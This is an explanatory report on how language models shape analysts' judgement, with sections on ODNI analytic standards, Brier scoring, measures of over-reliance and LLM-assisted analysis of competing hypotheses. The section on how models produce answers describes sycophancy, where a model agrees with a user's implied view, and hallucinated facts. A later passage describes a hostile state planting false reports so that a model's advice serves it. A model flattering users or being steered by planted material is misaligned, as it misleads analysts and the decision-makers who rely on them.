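# How Language Models Affect Analysts' Judgement, and the Risk of Over-Reliance

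## What analysts do and how their judgement is assessed

Analysts draw conclusions from incomplete evidence to inform someone else's decision. Intelligence agencies, police forces, banks and ministries all employ them, and in the past few years many analysts have begun to work with language models. These are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write prose, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Analysts use them to summarise documents, draft reports, suggest hypotheses and test arguments. A model can do much of this in seconds, but its answers can be fluent and still wrong, and analysts who accept a wrong answer pass it on under their employer's name. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow a model's wrong advice although their own judgement, or a feasible check, would have been right.

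Telling whether a model helps or harms analysts requires a measure of good analysis. The two broad kinds are rules for how analysts should reason and scores for how often their conclusions turn out to be true.

### From question to report

In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and military planners cannot inspect its missiles in person, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect the information and interpret it.

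An analyst's work usually starts with a question. A defence minister might ask whether a hostile state will test a long-range missile in the next six months. The analyst collects what the service holds, such as reports from agents, intercepted messages, satellite photographs and published news. Some of it is out of date, some conflicts, and some may be deliberate deception. Such material "often does not show the full picture", according to *Analysing intelligence*, a web page by MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The analyst weighs rival explanations, sometimes with a structured analytic technique (a written, step-by-step procedure for exposing assumptions and alternatives), and writes a draft. Colleagues and managers then challenge the reasoning and sourcing before the report goes out. The report normally opens with its key judgements, which give the main conclusions in a few sentences.

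In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this work in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* requires analysis to be objective, free of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources. A fifth standard adds nine rules of "tradecraft". Analysts must:

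- describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
- express and explain their uncertainty;
- keep information apart from assumptions and judgements;
- assess alternative explanations;
- address what matters to the reader;
- argue clearly and logically;
- explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier reports;
- make the most accurate judgement that the information allows;
- use visual material where it helps.

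Some of these duties conflict. Reading everything takes time, but a late report is useless, which is a large part of the appeal of a model that reads quickly. The third rule, however, is harder to follow when a model writes the draft, because it can combine a reported fact, an assumption and a conclusion in one smooth sentence. The analyst who signs the report has to be able to tell them apart.

The directive is unusually exact about uncertainty. It provides two sets of terms for likelihood, ties each term to a range of probabilities, and strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets.

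| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the evidence and logic behind it. An analyst might write that a missile test is likely, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgement relies on one agent with indirect access. ODNI forbids putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

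Researchers at the National Intelligence University trace the rule to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used the language of confidence without explaining it. The 2003 invasion followed, and then a fruitless search for the weapons. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether reports properly express uncertainty or confidence, and in 2007 the first version of Directive 203 made that a rule for analysts.

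Each US agency must now run a programme that reviews its reports against the standards, and ODNI conducts reviews across all the agencies and reports the findings to Congress. These reviews mostly examine how a report handles sources, reasoning and uncertainty. How well a report does on these points does not establish whether its conclusions are correct.

The directive does not apply to purely law-enforcement information, and private firms have their own rules. But police, financial and policy analysts do similar work. Police analysts look for links between offences and suggest where investigators should look next. Financial analysts forecast companies' earnings and value their shares for investors. Policy analysts estimate what a proposed law or programme would cost and achieve. Unlike US intelligence agencies, they often recommend a course of action.

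### Scoring a judgement

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance will happen. A single forecast is not enough to judge calibration, because a 70% forecast may have been sound even if the event did not happen.

The usual score for probability forecasts comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, in its simplest form, it is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

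Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the analyst gives the missile test a 70% chance and the test takes place, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If no test takes place, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average over many questions is above that would have done better by answering 50% every time.

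Because the error is squared, analysts get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. An analyst who believes the chance is 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% to sound decisive raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, stating f while believing q adds (f − q)² to the expected score, whether the analyst overstates or understates the probability.

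Analysts also score better if they can separate likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration does not measure. Imagine 200 questions on which 60 of the events happen. One analyst answers 30% every time, is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.21. Another answers 10% on 150 of the questions, where 15 of the events happen, and 90% on the other 50, where 45 happen. The second analyst is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, and would be more useful to a minister.

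Official probability terms are hard to score this way. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so if the event does not happen, the score could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.64. Anyone who wants to score analysts has to ask them for numbers. Under Directive 203, analysts should make accurate judgements and should not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong, but the directive sets no numerical score. It says only that clear wording allows accuracy to be checked "when all necessary information is available".

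In intelligence work, the outcome may not be known for years, if ever. In the Iraqi case, it took an invasion to settle the question. The missile question is easier to score, because after six months the test has either happened or not. Many other questions concern intentions, which a foreign leader may hide, change or not yet have formed. Some concern rare events, so an analyst sees only a handful of cases in a career. A good warning can also score badly because someone acted on it. If the minister acts on the analyst's 70% forecast and the hostile state calls off its test, the forecast scores 0.49, although it may have been correct when made.

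Whether analysts find out if they were right depends on the kind of work they do. A financial analyst can compare a forecast of quarterly earnings with the real figure within months. But a police analyst may never learn who committed an unsolved burglary, and a policy analyst seldom sees what would have happened without the policy.

Slow feedback makes it harder for analysts to learn when to trust a language model. People usually learn which advisers to trust by seeing when their advice turns out to be wrong. An analyst who accepts a bad suggestion from a model this year may not find out until after the model has been replaced, the analyst has moved to another post and a new minister has taken office.

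### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further by rewarding answers that people rate highly and, in fields such as programming, answers that pass an automatic test. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

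This basic process does not require the model to look anything up. If asked for the range of a missile, the model will produce a figure from patterns it learned in training, unless the text it has been given contains the figure. It produces estimates such as "likely" or "70%" in the same way, and only a record of scored forecasts can show whether they are calibrated.

Retrieval supplies some of the information a model lacks. A search program looks through a document store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. An agency can then get answers drawn from secret reports that were not in the model's training data, with references that an analyst can open and read. The search may still miss an essential report or return one that the agency has since withdrawn. The model may also misstate what a passage contains, so someone still has to check the answer against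 the reports it cites.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented event or source. A made-up missile launch, complete with date and location, can read exactly like a real one. Retrieval makes hallucinations less frequent but does not eliminate them. Models can also produce wrong hypotheses, which fact-checking will not catch if every fact in them is true and only the inference is wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that models generate many wrong but convincing hypotheses, and that analysts may give too much weight to assessments that sound authoritative.

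Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied view. One likely cause is that models are trained on people's ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. An analyst who asks why a state is preparing a missile test implies that it is preparing one, and may get back a tidy list of reasons. A colleague who asks why the state is holding off could get an equally tidy list from the same documents. This tendency is poorly suited to analysts' work, because their professional rules require them to consider contrary information.

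### Adoption by late 2026

Two years earlier, many American analysts had little access to these tools. According to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report involving the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, managers of analysts had banned generative AI or severely limited it, often to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) to examine how to present AI's contribution to senior readers.

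The largest change since then came from the Pentagon. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform with capabilities from Google's Gemini. Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, reports that staff could use it for research and writing documents, and that it was cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A month later the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a strategy that promises leading models to three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) calls it the department's third such strategy in four years. Two of the strategy's seven lead projects concern intelligence, and one of those aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in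 hours not years". The official announcement, Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, adds xAI's Grok to the available models.

The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, along with benchmarks for the models' objectivity, but the unclassified text does not require any measure of how well people judge with a model's help. The 30-day rule could make such a measure harder to obtain, since staff who have learned where one model tends to go wrong will soon be working with its successor.

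In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms in the coming years. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". It would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and flag trends for people to review. Ellis also said that in 2025 the agency had run more than 300 AI projects and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

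His distinction between helping and thinking is hard to maintain, because key judgements are a report's conclusions, and an analyst who starts from a model's draft of them starts from the model's conclusions. The comparison with tradecraft standards also has a weakness, because a model can make a report follow the rules on wording and structure without making it more accurate.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, defended the pace in a speech on 30 June (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). "We're going to take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go," he said, adding that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that "only people can decide which path to follow". Correcting course depends on noticing errors, which slow feedback makes difficult, though some errors surface fast. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led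 US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report of one such case.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is also moving to adopt AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, quotes its cybersecurity chief as saying that tasks which take days or weeks will be done "much faster". In a June 2026 memorandum, the president had told the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, according to Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, and the NSA planned a new AI centre as part of a reorganisation due to finish in January 2027.

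Allied agencies have disclosed less about what their analysts use. SecurityWeek reported that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said AI can help spies to translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks quicker than ever before". CyberScoop also quotes her on embedding AI in the agency's operations, though mainly for cyber defence. In Australia, The Strategist's *Australia’s intelligence community can’t meet the AI age with an analogue product* (2026) argues that AI is already changing what ministers and officials expect from intelligence, and that agencies will lose influence if their reports arrive too slowly or in the wrong form.

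## What counts as over-reliance

Suppose an analyst doubts that a hostile state will test a missile in the next six months, but a language model predicts that it will. Switching to the model's answer is over-reliance if that answer is wrong and the analyst knew better or could have checked. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which the analyst rejects correct advice and keeps a wrong answer. Reliance is appropriate when the analyst follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice, and researchers measure this case by case.

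Reliance is something people do, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank's adviser but decides that taking the advice is still the best choice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which occurs in a single case, from dependence, a lasting habit of letting a model do what one could do oneself.

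Researchers disagree on how to classify some cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes. One dispute is over cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. The traditional scheme counts the wrong final answer as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because the AI only confirmed what the person already thought, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also holds that they can't show reliance. For an analyst, the classification depends largely on whether a check was feasible. If opening a cited report would have exposed the shared mistake, an analyst who skipped it because the model agreed was also over-relying on the model.

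### Automation bias, complacency, anchoring and deference

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they overlook something because the machine did not flag it. An analyst makes an omission error if a model's summary leaves out a report of fuel deliveries to the launch site and the analyst never looks for one. Experiments on advice mostly miss omission errors because they record how people respond to an answer the AI has given.

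According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a person is complacent only if they oversee an automated system, check it less often than they should, and perform worse as a result. An analyst who opened every reference in the first week but opens one in twenty by the third month may have become complacent, although opening somewhat fewer is reasonable if the references keep proving sound. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of people working with automated and decision-support systems that long predate today's language models. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention, and that both affect experts as well as novices.

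Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees. An analyst who reads a model's estimate of 70% before forming their own may end up close to 70% without holding any view about the model's accuracy. This is partly why it matters that 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had people answer before they saw the advice. Answering first also gives researchers an initial answer to compare with the final one. The drawback, which Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) acknowledge in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, is that answering first makes people engage with the question, and many users of language models will skip that step.

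Justified deference can be hard to distinguish from over-reliance because the behaviour can look identical. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the one occasion when it is wrong, a measure based on the outcome of each case classes the decision as inappropriate, which seems absurd. The paper also describes two loan applications with the same details and the same AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the measure classes following the advice as appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

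Fok and Weld would therefore judge the strategy, and call reliance appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than they would. This is the right test of whether an analyst behaved sensibly. An analyst who passes it will still over-rely on the AI in some cases, just as a sound 70% forecast will sometimes be wrong. Counting cases is also useful, because it shows how many errors analysts made and whether they relied on the AI too much or too little.

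### Measuring reliance

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If an analyst puts the chance of a missile test at 40%, sees a model's estimate of 70% and moves to 61%, the weight on the advice is (61 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.7, meaning the analyst moved 70% of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the analyst adopted it in full. The weight is negative if people move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. It becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. Bo and colleagues asked people to guess the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They give the example of someone who started at 600, received advice of 544 and finished at 4,480, which is a weight of −69.3. They excluded such outliers.

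The weight of advice does not measure whether the analyst was wise to move. The move from 40% to 61% improves the analyst's Brier score from 0.36 to 0.15 if the test takes place, but worsens it from 0.16 to 0.37 if it does not. It is also not obvious how large a move should count as relying on the advice. In the jar experiment, people relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any real movement towards it counted, in 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and in 32.7% if they had to adopt it almost completely.

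When each answer is either right or wrong, researchers can use two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Both apply only to cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

- The rate of accepting good advice is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the AI was right and the person wrong.
- The rate of keeping one's own answer is the share in which the person does not switch, out of those where the AI was wrong and the person right.

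Bo and colleagues combine the two:

Appropriate reliance ratio = rate of accepting good advice / (1 − rate of keeping one's own answer against bad advice)

The denominator is the rate at which people accept bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that they accept good and bad advice at the same rate, so they are not telling the two apart. A ratio above 1 means that they accept good advice at a higher rate, while a ratio below 1 means that they would do better to reverse their choices.

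People in experiments often accept good advice only slightly more often than bad advice, which gives a ratio close to 1. Bo and colleagues gave members of the public difficult questions from the American law-school admission test, with advice from GPT-4o that was deliberately wrong half the time. Those who saw the plain advice accepted it in 66% of cases when it was good and 56% when it was bad, a ratio of about 1.2. Schemmer and colleagues had online participants sort real hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a simpler AI. Those who received no explanations accepted good advice 30% of the time and kept their own answer against bad advice 72% of the time, a ratio of about 1.05. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the ratio shows that they were mostly sticking to their first answer. Neither experiment involved professional analysts,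 and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review also relied on novices.

### One hundred questions

Suppose an analyst and a model each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60, only the analyst is right on 10, only the model is right on 20, and neither is right on 10. Alone, the analyst scores 70 and the model scores 80. They disagree on 30 questions, and the final score depends on whose answer the analyst chooses on those 30.

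| How the analyst settles disagreements | Accepts good advice | Keeps own answer against bad advice | Score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers to the model | 100% | 0% | 80 | 1 |
| Takes the model's side 90% of the time, regardless of merit | 90% | 10% | 79 | 1 |
| Selects with some skill | 80% | 60% | 82 | 2 |
| Selects perfectly | 100% | 100% | 90 | no finite value |

The third score is 60 + (0.8 × 20) + (0.6 × 10) = 82, and its ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. With perfect selection, the analyst accepts no bad advice, so the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. The score is still only 90, because the analyst and the model gave the same wrong answer on each of the last ten questions, and only a fresh check could correct those.

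An analyst who occasionally overrides the model without regard to merit scores lower on average than one who never does, because the model is right twice as often as the analyst when they disagree. On average, three such overrides correct one wrong answer and replace two right ones. On yes-or-no questions, an analyst scores higher than one who always defers to the model only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The skilled analyst meets this condition, with six correct overrides out of ten.

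A high ratio does not guarantee this. Someone who accepts good advice 30% of the time and bad advice 5% of the time has a ratio of 6 but scores only 75.5, because they reject 70% of the good advice. Interpreting the ratio therefore requires knowing the two rates behind it. Even someone with perfect rates can do poorly. Fok and Weld describe two people using an AI that is right 10% of the time, both of whom can always tell when it is right. The one who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the AI, and the one who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

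Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to find out where points are lost. Their baseline is the score of the person or the AI working alone, whichever is higher, which here is 80. Their benchmark is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two answers with the information available, which is 90 if that information always identifies the right one. They then ask how often the person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and whether the person does so on the right questions.

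The skilled analyst sides with the model on 20 of the 30 disagreements, as often as a perfect selector would, but falls eight points below the benchmark by rejecting four good suggestions and accepting four bad ones. The analyst who sides with the model 90% of the time does so on 27 disagreements, and so can score at most 83. Following the model too often therefore accounts for seven of this analyst's eleven lost points, and poor selection for the other four. Telling both analysts to trust the model less might help the second, but the first needs a better way to recognise errors.

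Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example of this problem. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow.

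### Should analysts defer to a more accurate model?

If the model scores 80 and the analyst 70, there is a serious argument that the analyst should stop arguing with it:

1. On questions of this kind, the model is right more often than the analyst.
2. When they disagree, the analyst cannot tell which cases the model has got wrong.
3. The model's record will hold, and in particular nobody is feeding it false material.
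4. The only thing that matters is the number of right answers.
5. Therefore the analyst should adopt the model's answer whenever they disagree.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to identify a false premise. The trials described later address how often models outperform people working alone or with models.

The track record has to come from the same kind of question as the one at hand. Suppose that half of the 100 questions concern published events and half concern leaders' intentions. On events, the model gets 47 right and the analyst 33. On intentions, the model gets 33 right and the analyst 37. The totals are still 80 and 70, but an analyst who defers only on events scores 84, even without being able to spot errors in individual answers. Fok and Weld compare this to a photographer who leaves the camera on automatic exposure except in snow. They also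 note that an analyst who defers because of the AI's overall record can never do better than the AI alone. Many analysts struggle to get any track record, because outcomes arrive slowly and agencies soon replace their models.

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can detect, from systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people may learn to spot. If all errors are random, analysts should always follow whichever is more accurate, the model or their own judgement. If some are systematic, deciding case by case can give better results. An analyst may also have information that the model lacks, such as a remark from a colleague that was never entered in the database.

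Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, since following it is much quicker than finding it, but a list of the factors that influenced a prediction of reoffending does not. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this, arguing that explanations can also help if they correlate with the truth without revealing it directly. That seems right in principle, since a weak clue that the model has misread a situation might justify an override if the analyst was already nearly undecided. But the analyst still has to be right in more than half of those overrides. A quotation from an agent's report is easy to check against the original, while a claim about what a foreign leader intends usually is not. The case for deference is therefore hardest to rebut on questions such as a leader's intentions, for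 which a track record is also hardest to obtain.

Much research on AI advice assumes a tool designed to serve its user. Schemmer and colleagues contrast this with financial advisers who steer clients towards products that increase their own bonuses. Even a carefully chosen model can give advice that serves a hostile state, if that state plants false reports where the model will find them. In the 100-question example, an opponent would need to turn only 11 of the model's right answers into wrong ones, and would choose which 11, to bring it below the analyst, provided that the analyst was not fooled as well. Analysts could not detect the deception from the model's record before it began. Analysts can be deceived too, so this risk is a reason for them to defer less to the model only if they have sources that the opponent has not reached, or know enough about how the material arrived to doubt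 it.

The remaining premise leaves out responsibility. All the schemes that Raees and Papangelis compare assume that a person stays in control and is responsible for the final decision. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) describes the same arrangement for language models. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds that people must know which decisions are theirs to make, however confidently the AI offers to make them.

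Analysts can defer to a model and still be responsible for the judgement, just as doctors answer for treatment based on laboratory tests that they could not carry out themselves. But analysts need a defensible reason for deferring, such as the model's record on similar questions, and have to tell the reader where the judgement came from. A minister who mistakes the model's view for an analyst's independent one has lost a second opinion without knowing it, and colleagues who used the same model may share its errors.

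The argument therefore holds only for some tasks. An analyst who sorts thousands of routine messages with a well-tested model, and checks a sample of its output, can reasonably defer to it on most of them. On a contested question about a hostile state's plans, the record is usually thin and deception is likely, so the model's higher average accuracy is a reason for analysts to reconsider their own answer but only a weak reason to abandon it.

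### When the answer is a page of text

All these measures work best when the AI gives one answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Analysts more often receive several paragraphs. A model's draft on the missile question might describe the fuel deliveries correctly, give the wrong date for an earlier test, and draw a conclusion the evidence does not support. An analyst who corrects the date and keeps the conclusion has rejected one part and relied on another. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that users may rely selectively on particular words, sentences or whole topics. A user may also accept a model's argument but reject its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance.

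Over-reliance is even harder to measure in conversation, because calculating the rates requires a first answer that the analyst reached alone, and an analyst who works with a model from the start never produces one. By the tenth exchange, the model may have influenced which hypotheses the analyst considers and how they frame the question, without giving any advice that they could accept or reject.

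Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, by counting edits or comparing meaning sentence by sentence. Counting edits can mislead badly, because adding two letters to "likely" reverses the judgement, and an analyst can rewrite every sentence but keep the model's reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted. That suits tasks with no single correct answer, but it again raises the problem of luck that Fok and Weld identified, and the problem of slow feedback.

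A more practical test, which Ibrahim and colleagues also mention, is to plant known errors in a model's output and see which claims people accept. Suppose a draft contains eight sound claims and two false ones. An analyst who keeps seven sound claims and one false one has accepted 88% of the sound claims and 50% of the false ones, a ratio of 1.75. The score has to include the sound claims, because otherwise an analyst who deleted everything would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* makes this a general requirement for tests of AI use.

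A simple count of the false claims an analyst accepts treats them all as equal. A wrong date in a footnote and a wrong key judgement each count once, although only the second is likely to change what a minister does. Claims may also depend on one another, so accepting one false premise can lead to several more errors. The test's designer must decide in advance which errors matter and how much, and experts may not agree on which claims about intentions are errors.

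## Language models as aids to structured reasoning

Structured analytic techniques require analysts to write down their evidence, assumptions and alternatives so that colleagues can challenge them. Intelligence agencies adopted these techniques long before language models existed, and researchers have since built tools in which a model carries out some or all of the steps. These tools are worth having only if the techniques improve judgement and the model is not biased towards the answer its user seems to want, and the evidence on both points is discouraging.

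### Five techniques and why analysts skip them

Suppose a state has massed troops near a neighbour's border, and a minister asks what it intends. An analyst could use any of these techniques:

- **Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH)** scores each piece of evidence against several hypotheses, such as an exercise, coercion and invasion, and favours the one with the least evidence against it.
- **A key assumptions check** lists the beliefs that an argument depends on, such as the belief that the state's leader controls the army, and asks whether each is sound.
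- **Devil's advocacy** gives someone the job of arguing against the prevailing view.
- **Red teaming** has analysts play the opponent and work out what they would do in its place.
- **Starbursting** produces questions that begin with who, what, when, where, why and how, and leaves the answers for later.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the structured reasoning technique that researchers have tested most. The former CIA officer Richards Heuer devised it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that official handbooks in the United States and Britain include it.

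Many analysts nevertheless avoid structured techniques. In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk to cyber-security analysts, Roberts (2025) describes them as hard to learn, use and teach, best done in teams, and too slow. Steven Rieber, who used to train US intelligence analysts, says in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips* that analysts told him the methods took a lot of time and effort, which busy people often could not spare. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

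### A worked example

To use ACH, an analyst lists the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how well each item fits each hypothesis. In this simplified version, 0 means consistent, 1 somewhat inconsistent, and 2 strongly inconsistent.

| Evidence | Exercise | Coercion | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three brigades have moved to the border | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last year the government announced an exercise for these dates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
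| The foreign minister demands that the neighbour leave a defence pact | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| An agent reports that the army's field hospitals have no blood supplies | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **2** | **1** | **3** |

Coercion has the lowest total, so it ranks first under ACH. The troop movement is the most alarming item on the list, but it fits all three hypotheses equally well, so it does not help distinguish between them. Analysts call evidence diagnostic if it does.

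A model can fill all twelve cells in seconds and also propose the rows and columns. Roberts built a prototype that prompts a model for a list of hypotheses, then for evidence for and against each, then for scores, and puts the results in a spreadsheet for a person to review. Some cells, such as those for the brigades, need little thought, but scoring the foreign minister's demand requires knowing how that government behaves during ordinary exercises. An analyst who thinks it often makes such demands might enter 1 instead of 2, which would tie the exercise hypothesis with the coercion hypothesis.

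If the model misses the word "no" in the agent's report, it will record that the hospitals do have blood supplies. An exercise would hardly need them, a coercive bluff might not, and an invasion would. The scores in that row would then change from 0, 0 and 2 to 2, 1 and 0, and the totals would become 4 for exercise, 2 for coercion and 1 for invasion, which moves invasion from last place to first.

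An invented item can do similar damage. Suppose the model adds a false report that the neighbour has already agreed to leave the pact, which makes coercion much less plausible and invasion somewhat less. Scoring that row 0 for an exercise, 2 for coercion and 1 for invasion would bring the original totals to 2, 3 and 4, making an exercise the leading hypothesis. But an invented fourth brigade would change nothing, because it fits every hypothesis. Analysts short of time should therefore check the most diagnostic items first, however minor they look.

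ACH includes a step that helps with this, in which the analyst removes items one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. In the matrix with the misread report on blood supplies, removing that report leaves invasion tied with coercion, while invasion stays ahead if any one of the other three items is removed. The warning of an invasion therefore depends on that report. A model can do the arithmetic for this step, but someone still has to open the report to find the mistake.

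### Does ACH improve judgement?

Dhami and colleagues ran the most detailed test on working analysts. They recruited 50 trainees at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience, and randomly assigned half to a half-day course in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). All 50 then had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They received the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and the share of each tribe that each fact described.

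The right answer was the Conda, which had a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose it (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have produced 25% correct answers. The experiment gives no sign of a large benefit or harm from ACH, but the groups were so small that it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent (they followed the rules of probability less closely) and marginally less accurate.

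Analysts who used ACH were more likely to list all 12 facts (92% against 68%), consider which facts were diagnostic (80% against 32%) and test whether their conclusion depended on a particular assumption (60% against 4%). The technique's supporters want to encourage these habits, but they did not lead to more right answers. Part of the reason may be how ACH treats base rates (how common each possibility is before anyone looks at the evidence).

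ACH has no step for base rates. Only three of the 25 analysts who used it took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not use it. The Conda were a better answer than the Acanda because there were six times as many of them. The Acanda made up 5% of the population and the Conda 30%, and their final probabilities were 8% and 46%. Dividing each final probability by the tribe's share of the population gives about 1.6 for the Acanda and 1.5 for the Conda, so the 12 facts alone favoured the two tribes almost equally.

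The same problem affects the border example. Suppose past build-ups of this kind were exercises ten times as often as attempts at coercion, and the evidence is three times as likely if the aim is coercion. An exercise is then still more than three times as likely as coercion, although ACH ranks coercion first. Bayes' rule combines the two figures correctly, by multiplying the base rate of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Dhami and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to ACH, but note that analysts may need software to apply it.

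Other experiments on ACH are no more encouraging. In 2019 Whitesmith tested it on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In a 2008 study with only 24 participants, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without analytic experience but not in people with such experience, who were less biased to begin with.

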